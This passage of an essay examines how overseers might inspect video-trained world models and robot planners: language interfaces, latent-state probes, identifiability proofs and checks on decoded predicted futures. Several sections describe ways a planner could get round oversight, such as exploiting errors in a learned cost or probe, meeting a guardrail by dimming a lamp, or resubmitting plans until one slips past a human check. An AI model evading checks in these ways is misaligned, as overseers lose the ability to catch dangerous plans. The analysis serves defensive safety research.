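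Here $p_{\text{human}}$ comes from a model of how scenes with people normally unfold, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the term. This resembles the penalty that kept the Minecraft agent close to human play. It might block the plan in Byrnes's example of people strapped to beds on heroin drips, because very few videos show anything like it. However, a planner could exploit errors in $p_{\text{human}}$ too. The term would also penalise good plans that no human has tried, including many of the inventions people hope to get from advanced AI. A $\beta$ small enough to allow those would give less protection against harmful new plans.

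## Attaching language to a model trained without it

Engineers can train a model on video first and later connect it to another model that has learned language. The combined system can then describe in words what the encoder detects. It can also turn written instructions into a goal, a video for the robot to copy, or a score for the robot's behaviour. A language model can also direct the agent by issuing one short order at a time. If these connections work well, a person could once again tell a robot to leave handwritten pages alone, or ask it what is on the table.

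### Descriptions of what the camera sees

To make V-JEPA 2 answer questions, Assran and colleagues connected its encoder to an ordinary language model. A small network called a projector converts the encoder's latent states into inputs that the language model can process much as it processes words. Training starts with captions and moves on to questions about images and then videos.

V-JEPA 2's encoder learned without captions, which researchers had generally considered a handicap. To test this, the team froze four encoders and trained the same language model on each with the same 18 million examples. V-JEPA 2 averaged 52.3% over seven video benchmarks, while the best of the others, which had learned from captioned images, averaged 49.1%. With 88.5 million examples and a different language model, V-JEPA 2 scored 84% on PerceptionTest, which covers skills such as memory and physics, but only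 44.5% on MVP, which uses pairs of nearly identical videos and gives credit only when a model gets both right.

Assran and colleagues add that training the encoder together with the language model improves the answers. The drawback for an overseer is that the language model then reads the output of an altered encoder, while the robot's planner still uses the original. With or without this joint training, the language model receives only encoded video. It can report that a cup is on the table, but it has no access to the cost the planner was minimizing when it reached for the cup.

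Chen, Shukor and colleagues (2025), in *VL-JEPA*, trained a model to predict the embedding of the correct answer to a question instead of the answer's words. A frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder processes the video, and a predictor combines the encoder's output with the question to predict the embedding. A small decoder turns the predicted embedding into text only when someone wants to read it. The first stage of training took four weeks on 192 graphics processors.

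The researchers compared this method with word-by-word training, using another encoder and the same data for both. After 15 million examples, the embedding model had the right label among its top five guesses 41% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the word-by-word model, and it had about half as many trainable parameters. Chen and colleagues explain the advantage with the example of a light switch. If someone asks what will happen when it is flipped, "the lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark" are both good answers. Word-by-word training treats them as unrelated because they share no words, whereas an embedding can place them close together. This makes learning easier, but an overseer may need to tell the two answers apart, because if a second lamp is on, the first is true and the second is false.

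VL-JEPA can also process a video continuously and write a sentence only when its embedding has changed a lot. This cut the number of sentences by a factor of about 2.85 without making the captions worse. A robot could use this method to report on its surroundings, but it might not report an event that barely changes the embedding, such as a hand moving close to a knife.

### Sentences as goals

In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) taught OpenAI's Minecraft policy to follow instructions, using about $60 of computing. They used MineCLIP, a model trained on Minecraft videos and their transcripts, which gives a clip and a matching sentence similar embeddings. They cut recordings of play into stretches and labelled each with the embedding of the clip at its end. Then, without using any text, they fine-tuned the policy to reproduce the recorded actions when given that embedding.

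A second network, the prior, turns the embedding of a sentence into the embedding of a video that would match it. It learned from 2,000 clips labelled by hand, which add up to less than half an hour of play, plus some pairs that software had matched automatically. For a sentence $y$, a goal embedding $z$ and the resulting behaviour $\tau$,

$$p(\tau,z\mid y)=p(z\mid y)\,p(\tau\mid z)$$

When told to collect dirt, the agent collected 75 times as much as the original policy did without instructions. It also reliably completed 12 of 13 simple tasks. After the team removed every instruction containing "dirt" or "dig" from the prior's training data, the agent could still dig on request, so its ability to connect those words to digging must have come mostly from MineCLIP.

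*GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) connected language to an agent that, unlike STEVE-1, has a world model. The world model learned from recordings of simulated walkers and a robot arm in a kitchen, with no captions or rewards. InternVideo2, an existing model that embeds both text and video, processed the same recordings. A network called the connector learned to turn InternVideo2's embedding of a clip into the world model's latent states for that clip.

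The connector has seen only embeddings of video, and embeddings of text lie in a somewhat different region. To bridge the gap, the researchers added noise to each video embedding $e_v$ and trained an aligner $f$ to remove it:

$$\min_f\;\lVert f(e_v+\text{noise})-e_v\rVert^2$$

The aligner treats the embedding of a sentence as another noisy video and moves it to where the matching video should be. The connector turns the result into a sequence of target states, $s_t^{\text{task}}$. The agent then practises inside the world model, and its reward at each step is the similarity between its imagined state and the target:

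$$r_t=\cos\!\big(g(s_t),\,g(s_t^{\text{task}})\big)$$

Here $g$ is a layer taken from the world model's decoder. GenRL averaged 0.80 on 14 tasks that occurred in its recordings, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is expert behaviour. It was nearly perfect at opening a microwave but scored only 0.46 on a task with the kitchen light.

GenRL can also decode its target states into images before the agent trains on them. Someone who typed "tidy the desk" could look at the images and rephrase the prompt if they show the wrong outcome. Mazzaglia and colleagues present this mainly as a convenience for adjusting prompts, but it would also let a person catch a misunderstanding before a robot acts on it.

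### A video of the task, or a score for it

UniPi, from *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (2023), uses the current camera image and a command to generate a whole video of what should happen next. An inverse dynamics model recovers the actions from the video's frames, and the robot carries them out. The system then generates a new video from wherever the robot has ended up, as *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (2023) describes in its replication, which trained the generator first on first-person videos of people and then on robot recordings. In the original tests, UniPi completed 46% to 76% of new instructions, depending on the kind of task.

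This helps with the goal photograph that showed a cup on the shelf and a lamp switched off. UniPi's video starts from the room as it is now, so if the lamp is on, it will probably stay on, because lamps rarely go off in videos of someone carrying a cup. Nobody has to set up the finished scene to photograph it, and the video shows how to reach the goal as well as the goal itself. But the robot copies whatever the generator shows, including a grip that looks fine on screen and would fail in a real hand.

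Engineers can also use words only to score what the agent does. A model that embeds both images and text compares the last $k$ frames with the instruction $y$:

$$r_t=\cos\!\big(e(x_{t-k+1},\dots,x_t),\,e(y)\big)$$

Mazzaglia and colleagues tested this as an alternative to their own method, GenRL. With the same world model and the same InternVideo2, it reached 0.70, not far below GenRL's 0.80. When a model that processes single images did the scoring instead, the result fell to 0.30, largely because of tasks that involve movement, since a single frame gives little indication of whether a figure is running or falling over. The simulated walker, for example, got 0.05 for running, compared with 0.70 when the video model did the scoring.

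Scoring an agent's behavior by its similarity to a text description requires no human comparisons for a new task, so it takes much less human effort than training a reward on people's choices between clips. The scores still come from a trained model, and an agent can exploit their errors. A high similarity to "a tidy kitchen" also doesn't show whether the robot cleaned up the mess or hid it.

### A language model that gives the orders

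Both STEVE-1 and GenRL handle short tasks best. STEVE-1 almost never built a tower when Lifshitz and colleagues asked for one directly, but it succeeded half the time when they asked for dirt first and then a tower. Splitting a similar task, making wooden planks, into two steps raised the success rate from almost zero to 70%. The researchers chose the steps themselves, gave them as video clips and switched from one to the next after a fixed time. They suggest that a language model could supply the steps instead.

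This arrangement would restore a good deal of oversight. The language model could write down its reasoning and check it against principles, and the agent would receive its orders as text that a person can read. Unlike a description generated separately, those orders would affect what the agent does. Between orders, however, the agent chooses its own actions. STEVE-1's training goals lie up to ten seconds ahead, and a robot could cause an accident in that time.

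Conditional instructions also require communication in both directions between the language model and the robot. For "if you find medicine, stop and ask", the language model has to receive a report that the robot has found medicine, and the robot has to stop when told. If each step independently works 90% of the time, the rule works 81% of the time.

### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, describes an "attribution problem" with every system that puts latent states into words. Nobody can tell from the description alone how much of it came from the encoder. A language model trained on a lot of text about kitchens can describe one fluently and correctly even if the encoder passed on very little information. Liu argues this without testing it on a language model.

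Suppose that the stove is off in 95 of every 100 training videos of kitchens, and that the encoder doesn't represent whether a stove is on. The language model will learn to output "the stove is off" every time, which will be right for 95% of the videos and wrong for every video in which the stove is on. An overseer who checks it against ordinary videos will be impressed by its accuracy.

In the opposite failure, the encoder represents something that the language model doesn't report. *V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested models on two copies of a clip shown on one screen, asking whether one copy ran faster than, slower than or at the same speed as the other. A simple probe read the correct answer from V-JEPA's frozen states 86.7% of the time, and 83.5% after the projector. The attached language model, trained on the usual captions and questions, was right 33.7% of the time, no better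 than guessing. Changing the speed left its answer the same 89% of the time.

This happens because captions and questions seldom require information about speed. A language model can produce most captions and answers by recognising the objects, so training doesn't teach it to use the rest of the information it receives. Kim and colleagues therefore made training examples in which recognising the objects doesn't help. For example, they took a clip of someone closing a rice cooker, played it backwards so that the person appears to open it, and asked the same question about both versions.

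Write the encoder's states for the two clips as $c+d$ and $c-d$, where $c$ is what they share and $d$ is the difference. If the language model scores "closing" by a weighted sum with weights $g$, the scores are

$$g\cdot c+g\cdot d\qquad\text{and}\qquad g\cdot c-g\cdot d$$

A positive score means "closing". With $g\cdot c=2$ and $g\cdot d=0.5$, the scores are 2.5 and 1.5, so the model classifies both clips as "closing" and gets one wrong. To get both right, $g\cdot d$ must exceed the absolute value of $g\cdot c$, so the model has to rely on the movement.

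Examples of this kind made up only about 6% of the training data, but with them, accuracy on the speed questions rose from 33.7% to 92.8%, and later to 98.7%. The researchers then ran a test that bears directly on Liu's problem. When they deleted eight directions related to speed from the encoded video, accuracy on another set of speed questions fell from 98.9% to 65.7%. Deleting a random part of the same size left it at 97.2%. The same language model also did far worse on speed when it received the states of an image encoder trained on captions. So these particular answers depend on V-JEPA's states, and engineers can check other kinds of answer by deleting the relevant states and seeing whether the answer changes.

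They can do this only for properties they have thought of and can locate. The training fix has a similar limit. Software can reverse a clip or speed it up, but no similar edit turns a secure grip into one that is about to slip, so somebody would have to film or simulate both.

### What an instruction can and can't do

STEVE-1 often ignored its instructions and did what Minecraft players usually do. At each moment the policy gives every possible action a score. Lifshitz and colleagues computed the scores twice, once with the goal $z$ and once with only the observations $o$, and exaggerated the difference:

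$$f_{\text{guided}}=(1+\lambda)\,f(o,z)-\lambda\,f(o)$$

Suppose walking scores 2 with or without the goal, while digging scores 1.5 with it and 0 without it. The agent will tend to walk when $\lambda=0$. Setting $\lambda=1$ leaves walking at 2 but raises digging to 3, so the agent will tend to dig. At the best setting of $\lambda$, the agent collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as it did with $\lambda=0$.

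An instruction therefore shifts this agent away from its habits, and engineers choose how large the shift is. Some of those habits may be worth keeping. If stopping at a cliff edge scores 2 without the goal and 1.5 with it, then $\lambda=5$ lowers the score to −1. Raising $\lambda$ to make the agent more obedient would also remove any caution that the goal makes slightly less likely.

A planner follows its goal more strictly, because it only searches for actions that minimize a cost function. But it follows the goal's embedding, which may differ from what the person meant. Given a video of someone punching a cow, STEVE-1 may run to the nearest animal and punch that instead. The clip used to request a tower showed a tower of logs, and the agent sometimes collected logs before building. GenRL's target states were often slightly in motion even when the instruction was to hold still. A goal made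 from a sentence, like a goal photograph, can contain details nobody asked for.

Prohibitions are harder still. "Leave the lamp alone" means the lamp should stay as it is, whether on or off. STEVE-1's prior receives only the sentence, so it can't choose a goal that depends on the lamp's state. Lifshitz and colleagues suggest also giving it the current observation. Even then, a goal embedding is a single point for the agent to approach, so it can't express a rule that forbids some outcomes and permits all others. That still requires a guardrail or a veto, whose rules could perhaps also be given in words. The scores of STEVE-1 and GenRL come from requests such as digging, running and opening a microwave, so they are little evidence of how either would handle prohibitions.

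Compressing a sentence into one vector also loses some of its grammar. Chen and colleagues tested this with sets of three sentences, two that describe the same picture in different words and one that is wrong. A text encoder passes if it places the two correct sentences closer to each other than either is to the wrong one. An encoder that placed sentences at random would pass a third of the time.

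| How the wrong sentence differs | VL-JEPA | VL-JEPA after training on questions |
|---|---|---|
| Another object | 90.1% | 90.9% |
| Another attribute | 72.2% | 68.5% |
| Another relation | 52.2% | 47.4% |
| Two attributes swapped | 62.9% | 55.4% |
| Two objects swapped | 42.0% | 29.8% |

The encoder represents which things a sentence mentions well, but represents their roles poorly. "Take the cup and leave the plate" and "take the plate and leave the cup" contain the same words but ask for opposite things. Before its training on questions, VL-JEPA was the best model in the comparison at telling such sentences apart. CLIP, an older and widely used model, passed only 13.5% of the tests with swapped objects, which is worse than chance. This is presumably because it represents two sentences with the same words as more similar than two with the same meaning.

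Some robot controllers use this kind of encoder to process instructions. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (Lee, 2026) describes one that turns the instruction into a single CLIP vector, which helps it choose from a fixed set of skills. It succeeded in 40% of 200 simulated episodes in a first test that Lee describes as preliminary. The instruction can only select from those skills, so the user can't predict what a request for anything else will do.

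STEVE-1 also seems to respond to a sentence largely as a collection of words. It collected 9.2 blocks of dirt on average when told to "get dirt", and 26.7 when told to "get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt, gather a ton of dirt, collect dirt". A person would hear the longer prompt as roughly the same order repeated, but for STEVE-1 each repetition probably moves the goal embedding closer to videos of digging. Adding "but not near the house" might move the embedding towards videos of houses.

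### Is it enough to add language last?

There is a good argument for adding language after a model has learned from video. Animals get around the physical world without words, and children know that a dropped spoon will fall before they can say so. Children later learn words for things they already understand. On this view, a model that learns from video first will have better concepts for words to name, and engineers lose little by waiting to add language.

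The experiments support part of this. Language models answered questions about video, especially about speed, better with V-JEPA's encoders than with encoders trained on captions. For describing movement, it appears better to add language after the encoder has been trained than to train the encoder with it.

Language may also help a model predict further ahead than it could from video alone. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned VL-JEPA to predict what a cook would do ten seconds later, its recall was 11.7%, compared with 7.1% for V-JEPA 2 with an encoder of the same size. One second ahead, the two were nearly equal. The advantage may come from phrases such as "making an omelette", which summarise a long activity, although VL-JEPA had also trained on more data. Its visual encoder stayed frozen throughout pretraining, so its training still counts as adding language late. But its predictor learned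 from language, whereas attaching a language model that only reads the encoder's states doesn't change the planner's predictions.

The comparison with children also fails here. A child who learns what "mine" means changes how she behaves around other people's toys, because the same mind learns the word and reaches for the toy. In most of the systems above, the language model that has learned the concept of ownership and the planner that moves the arm are separate networks. A language model directing the robot might well refuse to tell it to steal a bicycle. But if the instruction is "bring something to ride on", the planner will compare the bicycles in the rack by how easily the robot can reach them, regardless of who owns them.

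## Reading the latent state

A language model attached to a video encoder can describe a stove correctly even if the encoder passed on nothing about it, so engineers who want to know what a model represents may do better to examine its latent state directly. To learn whether a robot's model tracks the distance to the nearest person, for example, they have to find out whether the distance is present in the latent state, where it is, and whether the model uses it. Trained probes can show that the distance is present. Mathematical guarantees called identifiability results can narrow down where it is under certain conditions. To show that the model uses the distance, engineers need an intervention, which means changing one thing and measuring what else changes.

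### Is the variable there?

To build a linear probe, engineers freeze the model, collect scenes in which they know the true distance $d$, and fit weights $w$ and an offset $c$ so that

$$d\approx w\cdot s+c$$

If the probe also works on new scenes, the latent state $s$ contains the distance in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Engineers often prefer a simple probe because a more powerful one might instead compute the distance from other visual details.

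A high score means little without a comparison. Kim and colleagues could tell from V-JEPA's states which of two directions things were moving, with 98.8% accuracy. But the same test on SigLIP, an image encoder trained on captioned pictures, gave 97.4%. The gap was wider when the test was whether a clip was running forwards or backwards, with 80.8% for V-JEPA and 65.3% for SigLIP.

Probe accuracy also depends on the scene. *MotionJEPA* (2026) ran probes in simulated environments with a static wood texture added. For several physical quantities, probes on LeWorldModel's states had much larger errors than probes on the best alternative's states, in some cases more than 30 times larger. A good probe score in a plain laboratory is therefore weak evidence that the probe will work in a cluttered kitchen.

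Probe results also depend on the layer. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) probed every layer of V-JEPA 2's encoder. Probes could read a ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through. Information about physics peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output. V-JEPA 2's robot planner compares states from the encoder's output, so a variable that a probe finds easily in the middle layers may be less accessible to the planner.

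Researchers can also look for knowledge of physics without training a probe. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, borrowed a method from research on infants. They played V-JEPA pairs of nearly identical videos, one of which showed something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. At each step the model predicted the next latent state, $\hat s_{t+1}$, and the researchers recorded how far off it was:

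$$\text{surprise}_t=\lVert \hat s_{t+1}-s_{t+1}\rVert$$

The model passes if its surprise is higher for the impossible video. V-JEPA passed 98% of the time on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, where guessing would give 50%. Two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored barely higher than untrained networks, though newer models have long since replaced both.

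Scores vary widely around the average, depending on the kind of physics. On GRASP, a smaller V-JEPA scored 98.1% on whether objects need support, compared with 58.4% for untrained networks. It did not do significantly better than untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other, which a robot carrying a knife would need to get right. Garrido and colleagues suspect this is because the model processes too few frames per second. For each property, they chose the length of preceding video that gave the best score, so these are best-case results.

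The higher surprise might also come from unusual motion, since an object that suddenly jumps across the screen breaks the usual patterns of motion in video whether or not the model represents objects. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in the conference poster *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, separated the two explanations by flipping videos or playing them backwards. A left-right mirror image is still physically possible, but turning a falling ball upside down makes it fall upwards. On GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise rose for the upside-down and reversed videos but not for the mirror images, as it should if it tracks physical plausibility. The pattern was the opposite on IntPhys, so V-JEPA's 98% on that benchmark is less convincing than its 66% on GRASP. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) adds that surprise follows similar curves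 over time for both videos in a pair, so a little noise could decide which average is higher.

Liu tried a probe that uses neither labels nor language. It assigns each latent vector one of eight symbols, according to which of eight learned reference points $e_k$ is nearest:

$$\text{symbol}=\arg\min_k\lVert s-e_k\rVert$$

Liu then compared how often the symbols occurred in videos of contrasting actions, chosen to differ in grasp angle, object shape or movement timing. All three comparisons showed statistically significant differences, but the symbols carried only 0.036 to 0.117 bits about which kind of action was on screen. Liu compares this with 3 bits, the most that eight symbols can carry, but telling two equally common kinds of action apart takes only 1 bit. The symbols were about as informative as a yes-or-no signal that is right 61% to 70% of the time.

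Liu argues that the numbers are small because V-JEPA 2 has learned physical structure that all the actions share. They could also be small because eight symbols are too few. The actions differ in more ways than grasp or timing, so the symbols may reflect those other differences, and Liu acknowledges this limit by calling the actions proxies. A symbol has no meaning until someone checks which videos produce it.

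### Where is it?

A latent state can contain a variable but mix it with others. Linear identifiability limits how complicated the mixture can be. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved it for LeJEPA, a method that trains an encoder to give neighbouring frames similar latent states while SIGReg keeps the states' overall distribution Gaussian. They make three assumptions about the true variables of the world, such as positions and brightness:

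- The variables are independent of each other, and each one changes independently of the others.
- Their overall distribution is the same in the first frame as in the second.
- Each variable's next value depends on its current value, plus random noise.

Theorem 1 adds that the variables are Gaussian and change in a particular way. If $z$ is the list of $N$ true variables, $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$ is the correlation between one frame and the next, then

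$$z'=\rho z+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

Write $h(z)$ for the latent state that the encoder produces when the world is in state $z$. Training minimises the average of $\lVert h(z')-h(z)\rVert^2$ while keeping $h(z)$ Gaussian. The theorem shows that the loss can't fall below $2(1-\rho)N$, and that it reaches this minimum only if

$$h(z)=Qz$$

where $Q$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The encoder may turn the world's variables around, but it can't bend or stretch them.

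The proof compares how well different functions of a variable persist from frame to frame. Take a single variable with $\rho=0.9$. Its correlation with its own next value is 0.9. For its square, the correlation is $0.9^2=0.81$, and for a suitable cubic it is $0.9^3\approx0.73$. Shifted and scaled correctly, these functions are the first Hermite polynomials, and any function of a Gaussian variable with finite variance is a weighted sum of them. Suppose a latent number has mean 0 and variance 1, and shares $w_1$, $w_2$, $w_3$ and so on of its variance come from the linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts. Its correlation between frames is then

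$$w_1\rho+w_2\rho^2+w_3\rho^3+\dots\le\rho$$

and it adds 2 minus twice this correlation to the loss. A purely linear number adds 0.2, while one that is half linear and half quadratic adds 0.29. Any curvature raises the loss, so the best encoder is linear. Its outputs must also be uncorrelated and have equal variance, which leaves only rotations and reflections.

Conversely, Theorem 2 shows that if every best encoder with uncorrelated, equal-variance outputs is linear, then the world's variables must be Gaussian. With any other distribution, the function of a variable that persists best still increases with the variable, but not linearly. It is linear only if the logarithm of the variable's probability density is quadratic, which means the variable is Gaussian.

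Another theorem covers training that ends with a loss a small amount $\delta$ above the minimum. The main part of the error in recovering the variables is then at most $\delta/(2\rho(1-\rho))$. At $\rho=0.99$ this bound is about $50\delta$, so the guarantee is weak for variables that barely change between frames unless the loss is very close to the minimum.

Real-world variables are often not Gaussian, so Klindt and colleagues tested what happens when the assumptions fail. They trained encoders on images of a simulated robot arm whose true variables were its two joint angles. When they sampled the angles from a Gaussian, which covers every direction evenly, the angles linearly explained 95% of the variation in the latent state. When the images came from 10,000 episodes in which a goal-directed policy moved the arm, the angles never explained more than 50%. Probes could still explain up to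 87% of the variation in a single joint. But when the training pairs were consecutive frames, a probe explained 71% of the variation in one joint and essentially none in the other.

The policy's data broke several assumptions, since the angles were not Gaussian, the joints moved at different rates and angles can wrap around. The experiment doesn't show which of these was responsible for the result. The result is still a problem for an agent that gathers its own training data, because as the agent gets better at reaching its goals, it takmore direct routes and sees less of everything else. Klindt and colleagues recommend exploring in something like a random walk. That is easy for a simulated arm, but harder for a robot that works near people. If the robot always stays two metres away from them, it will collect no examples of shorter distances, but moving at random among them while holding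 a knife would be dangerous.

### Finding the person in a rotated state

Even when the theorem holds exactly, the rotation makes a difference to safety. Suppose the world has two variables, both on a standardised scale: the distance to a person, $d$, and the brightness of a lamp, $b$. The encoder rotates them by 45 degrees:

$$s_1=\frac{d-b}{\sqrt2},\qquad s_2=\frac{d+b}{\sqrt2}$$

The robot is at $d=2$ with the lamp at $b=0$, and the goal picture shows $d=0$ and $b=1$. The squared distance to the goal in the true variables is $2^2+1^2=5$. In the latent state, the robot is at $(1.41,\,1.41)$ and the goal is at $(-0.71,\,0.71)$, so the squared distance is $2.12^2+0.71^2=5$. Because the two distances are equal, the planner can head for the goal without anyone knowing about the rotation.

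A rule about the person, by contrast, requires scenes with known distances. If an engineer assumed that $s_1$ was the distance, the robot could satisfy the guardrail by dimming the lamp. The correct formula is $d=(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$. In this example, three well-chosen scenes are enough to fit the two weights and an offset. LeWorldModel's state has 192 numbers, so a general linear probe would need at least 193 scenes, and more if the measurements are noisy.

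Retraining the encoder could produce another rotation. The guardrail could then read the wrong variable, like the knife guardrail that ended up measuring brightness, until engineers refitted the probe with labelled scenes. Klindt and colleagues prove their planning theorem for costs that don't change under rotation, such as the distance to an encoded goal. Most safety rules are about one particular variable, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

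Varied actions can remove the rotation. *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) proved that a JEPA can recover each variable as a separate number if different actions change the variables in sufficiently different ways. The order of the numbers stays arbitrary, and each may be stretched or reversed, but engineers can examine them one at a time. In simulations, agreement between the latent numbers and the true variables rose from 0.86 with five distinct actions to 0.96 with fifty, on a scale from 0 to 1.

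In the same study, a nonlinear decoder applied to PLDM's latent state explained 98.9% of the variation in the true state of one visual environment. But PLDM's agreement score for separate variables was only 0.485, so the information was there, though thoroughly mixed together.

The proof by Liu and colleagues also requires that the actions affect how every variable changes. A robot's movements affect its distance to a person, but usually not whether the person is asleep or willing to be touched, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a world that includes such variables.

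In large video models, a variable may not lie along a single direction. Joseph and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 represents the direction of motion in a circular arrangement spread over dozens of dimensions, so an engineer has to adjust dozens of numbers together to change the represented direction of motion. This finding doesn't contradict the LeJEPA theorem, because V-JEPA 2 uses a different training objective and an angle isn't a Gaussian variable.

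### Does the model use it?

A probe can find information that the rest of the model doesn't use, so Joseph and colleagues intervened on V-JEPA 2's attention heads, which pass information between patches of the video. Suppressing the local processing of certain heads about a third of the way through the model substantially reduced performance on physics tests but hardly changed the recognition of objects in still images. The part of the state that encodes motion direction barely overlapped with the part that separates possible from impossible events. The model apparently doesn't compute direction once and reuse it everywhere, so correcting the direction in one place might leave other judgments unchanged.

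Engineers who don't know which variables to look for can train a sparse autoencoder. It approximates each latent state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary $D$:

$$s\approx Df,\qquad \text{with most entries of } f \text{ equal to zero}$$

Each entry of $f$ is a feature. The model has no vocabulary for naming features, so people name each one by looking at the scenes in which it is most active.

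In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) tried to read the latent state of a driving planner that contains no language model. The planner scores 50 candidate trajectories and chooses the one with the lowest score, but it isn't a world model because it doesn't predict how the scene will change. Its inputs are a camera image, the car's recent motion and an order to go straight, left or right. Groups of features revealed that order with 98.3% accuracy, which is less impressive than it sounds because the order was one of the inputs.

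When Gagvani and colleagues edited an image to turn a green traffic light red and left the other inputs alone, a few features changed sharply and the planner switched to stopping. They then increased individual features by hand and measured how hard the planner braked. If features that respond to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians also cause braking, a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking should have the same sign. They did in 61% of cases, with a correlation of only 0.17. Someone who named a feature "stop sign" after looking at images would often be wrong about its effect on the car. The researchers used only recorded drives, so the planner's output couldn't affect what the camera recorded next.

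Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, start from the effect on the planner. They replace a feature $f_i$ with its average value $\bar f_i$ and measure how much one of the planner's scores, $g$, changes:

$$I_i=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,g(f)-g(f\text{ with }f_i=\bar f_i)\,\bigr|$$

This shows which features matter for tasks such as avoiding collisions or obeying traffic lights. Suppressing features associated with mistakes reportedly improved both, without retraining. So features can help repair a planner even if their names are unreliable, provided someone measures what the features do.

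A world model can also learn the wrong cause of an event. If the cooks in its training videos always turn off the stove when they lift the pan, it could learn that lifting the pan turns off the stove. It would still predict similar videos accurately.

Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, address this by intervening on the simulated world instead of the latent state. They save a simulator's exact state and run it twice, once with an action $a$ and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. The model has to predict the difference between the two resulting latent states:

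$$\Delta s=s^{\,a}-s^{\,\text{reference}}$$

Anything that would have happened without the action occurs in both runs and largely cancels out. In a synthetic world with objects and irrelevant variables, a model had to pick the one variable that an action directly affected. It chose an irrelevant variable in every test. When it was also trained on which variable changed first in the paired runs, it chose correctly 99.95% of the time. The model with the lowest prediction error in that comparison didn't represent which variable the action directly affected, so its low error would have been a poor reason to trust it.

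The method also reduced LeWorldModel's error in predicting the effects of actions by 28.4%, compared with a version trained on the same runs without comparing them. But on a new set of ordinary actions, the model's predictions of how far a block moved were no better. The method also needs a simulator that can return to exactly the same state, and a real kitchen with people in it can't be reset that way.

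### Looking for harm and consent

All these experiments concern things like speed, joint angles and traffic lights. None of them tested for harm or consent, so they leave open whether a video model represents either.

Engineers could start by training a probe on clips of people getting hurt and clips of people who are fine. But the probe might just learn to detect blood or screaming faces. For a stricter test, they could train it on cuts and falls, then try it on suffocation, with surgery and stage fights as counterexamples. If the probe passed, they could shift a latent state along the direction it found and decode what the world model predicts next. If the predicted person starts limping or others rush to help, the model probably uses something like harm in its predictions. If nothing changes, the probe may have found a direction that the model doesn't use to predict what happens next.

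Consent would be harder to detect, since no probe can distinguish a bicycle's owner from a thief if their videos are identical. A probe might detect nods and flinches, but people also nod for reasons other than consent and can refuse without flinching.

Even a good harm probe would be risky as a term in the planner's cost, because the planner could exploit the probe's errors, as it could with any learned cost. Using the probe only to check finished plans makes those errors harder to exploit. But if the robot keeps proposing new plans until one passes, it is still searching for the probe's errors.

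## Reading imagined futures before the agent acts

A planner chooses actions based on the futures its world model predicts for them, so people could inspect the predicted future first and stop the robot if something in it is wrong. Ivan Vendrov's *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, published in 2022 soon after LeCun's design, argues that if engineers can understand the world model's hidden states, they can see what the agent plans to do and check the plan for catastrophic states before it acts. With a network that maps observations straight to actions, they would have to infer the agent's goals from its activations.

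As a procedure, this means taking the planner's chosen actions $a^*_t$, running them through the world model, decoding each predicted state into an image, and letting the robot move only if the images pass a check:

$$s_{t+1}=\text{Pred}(s_t,a^*_t),\qquad \hat x_t=\text{Dec}(s_t),\qquad \text{execute only if }\hat x_1,\dots,\hat x_H\text{ pass}$$

Suppose the engineers of the soup-carrying robot forgot to include a guardrail for children. The planner would choose the straight route, but a viewer would see the pot passing over a child's head and reject the plan. This check can catch a mistake in the cost function that nobody anticipated, which no term in the function can do.

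Vendrov warned that a sufficiently powerful agent could learn to model the check and avoid it. A much simpler planner can get past the check by trying repeatedly. If viewers miss 5% of dangerous plans, and the planner submits a new dangerous plan after every refusal, at least one of the first 20 has a 64% chance of getting through. A refusal should therefore stop the robot, or at least bring in a person, before the planner searches again. Vendrov also expected each extra "nine" of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, say) to require about ten times the resources.

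### Turning the plan into pictures

Some world models make the decoding step easy. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares three main types. Video generators already output images. Models like DreamerV3 predict compact latent states and include a decoder that turns those states into images. A JEPA never reconstructs pixels, so it produces no images for a viewer to inspect.

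Viewers mostly have to rely on images, because few models offer anything else. Of 163 papers that present a world model, Wang and colleagues found only 6 whose model lets a user query the state of objects or physical quantities while it runs, such as how far the pot will be from the child.

Engineers can get a decoder without building a video generator. *DREAMSTEER* (2026) predicts the latent states of an existing image tokenizer and uses the tokenizer's frozen decoder to display them. In one predicted clip, a robot toggles a light switch and the light changes.

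A decoder trained afterwards for a JEPA could invent details. Suppose the latent state $s$ records that the robot is holding a knife but not which way the knife points, and that it points down in 95% of the training images. A decoder trained to minimise squared error produces the average image, while a generative decoder draws one realistic image at random:

$$\text{Dec}(s)=\mathbb{E}[x\mid s]\qquad\text{or}\qquad \hat x\sim p(x\mid s)$$

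If the planner's state doesn't represent which way a knife points, a decoder that averages the possible images produces a blur, which at least shows the viewer that something is missing. A generative decoder produces a sharp image of the knife, usually pointing down, and the viewer approves the plan because of a detail that the planner never represented. Decoding the same state many times would help, since the knife would point up in some of the images.

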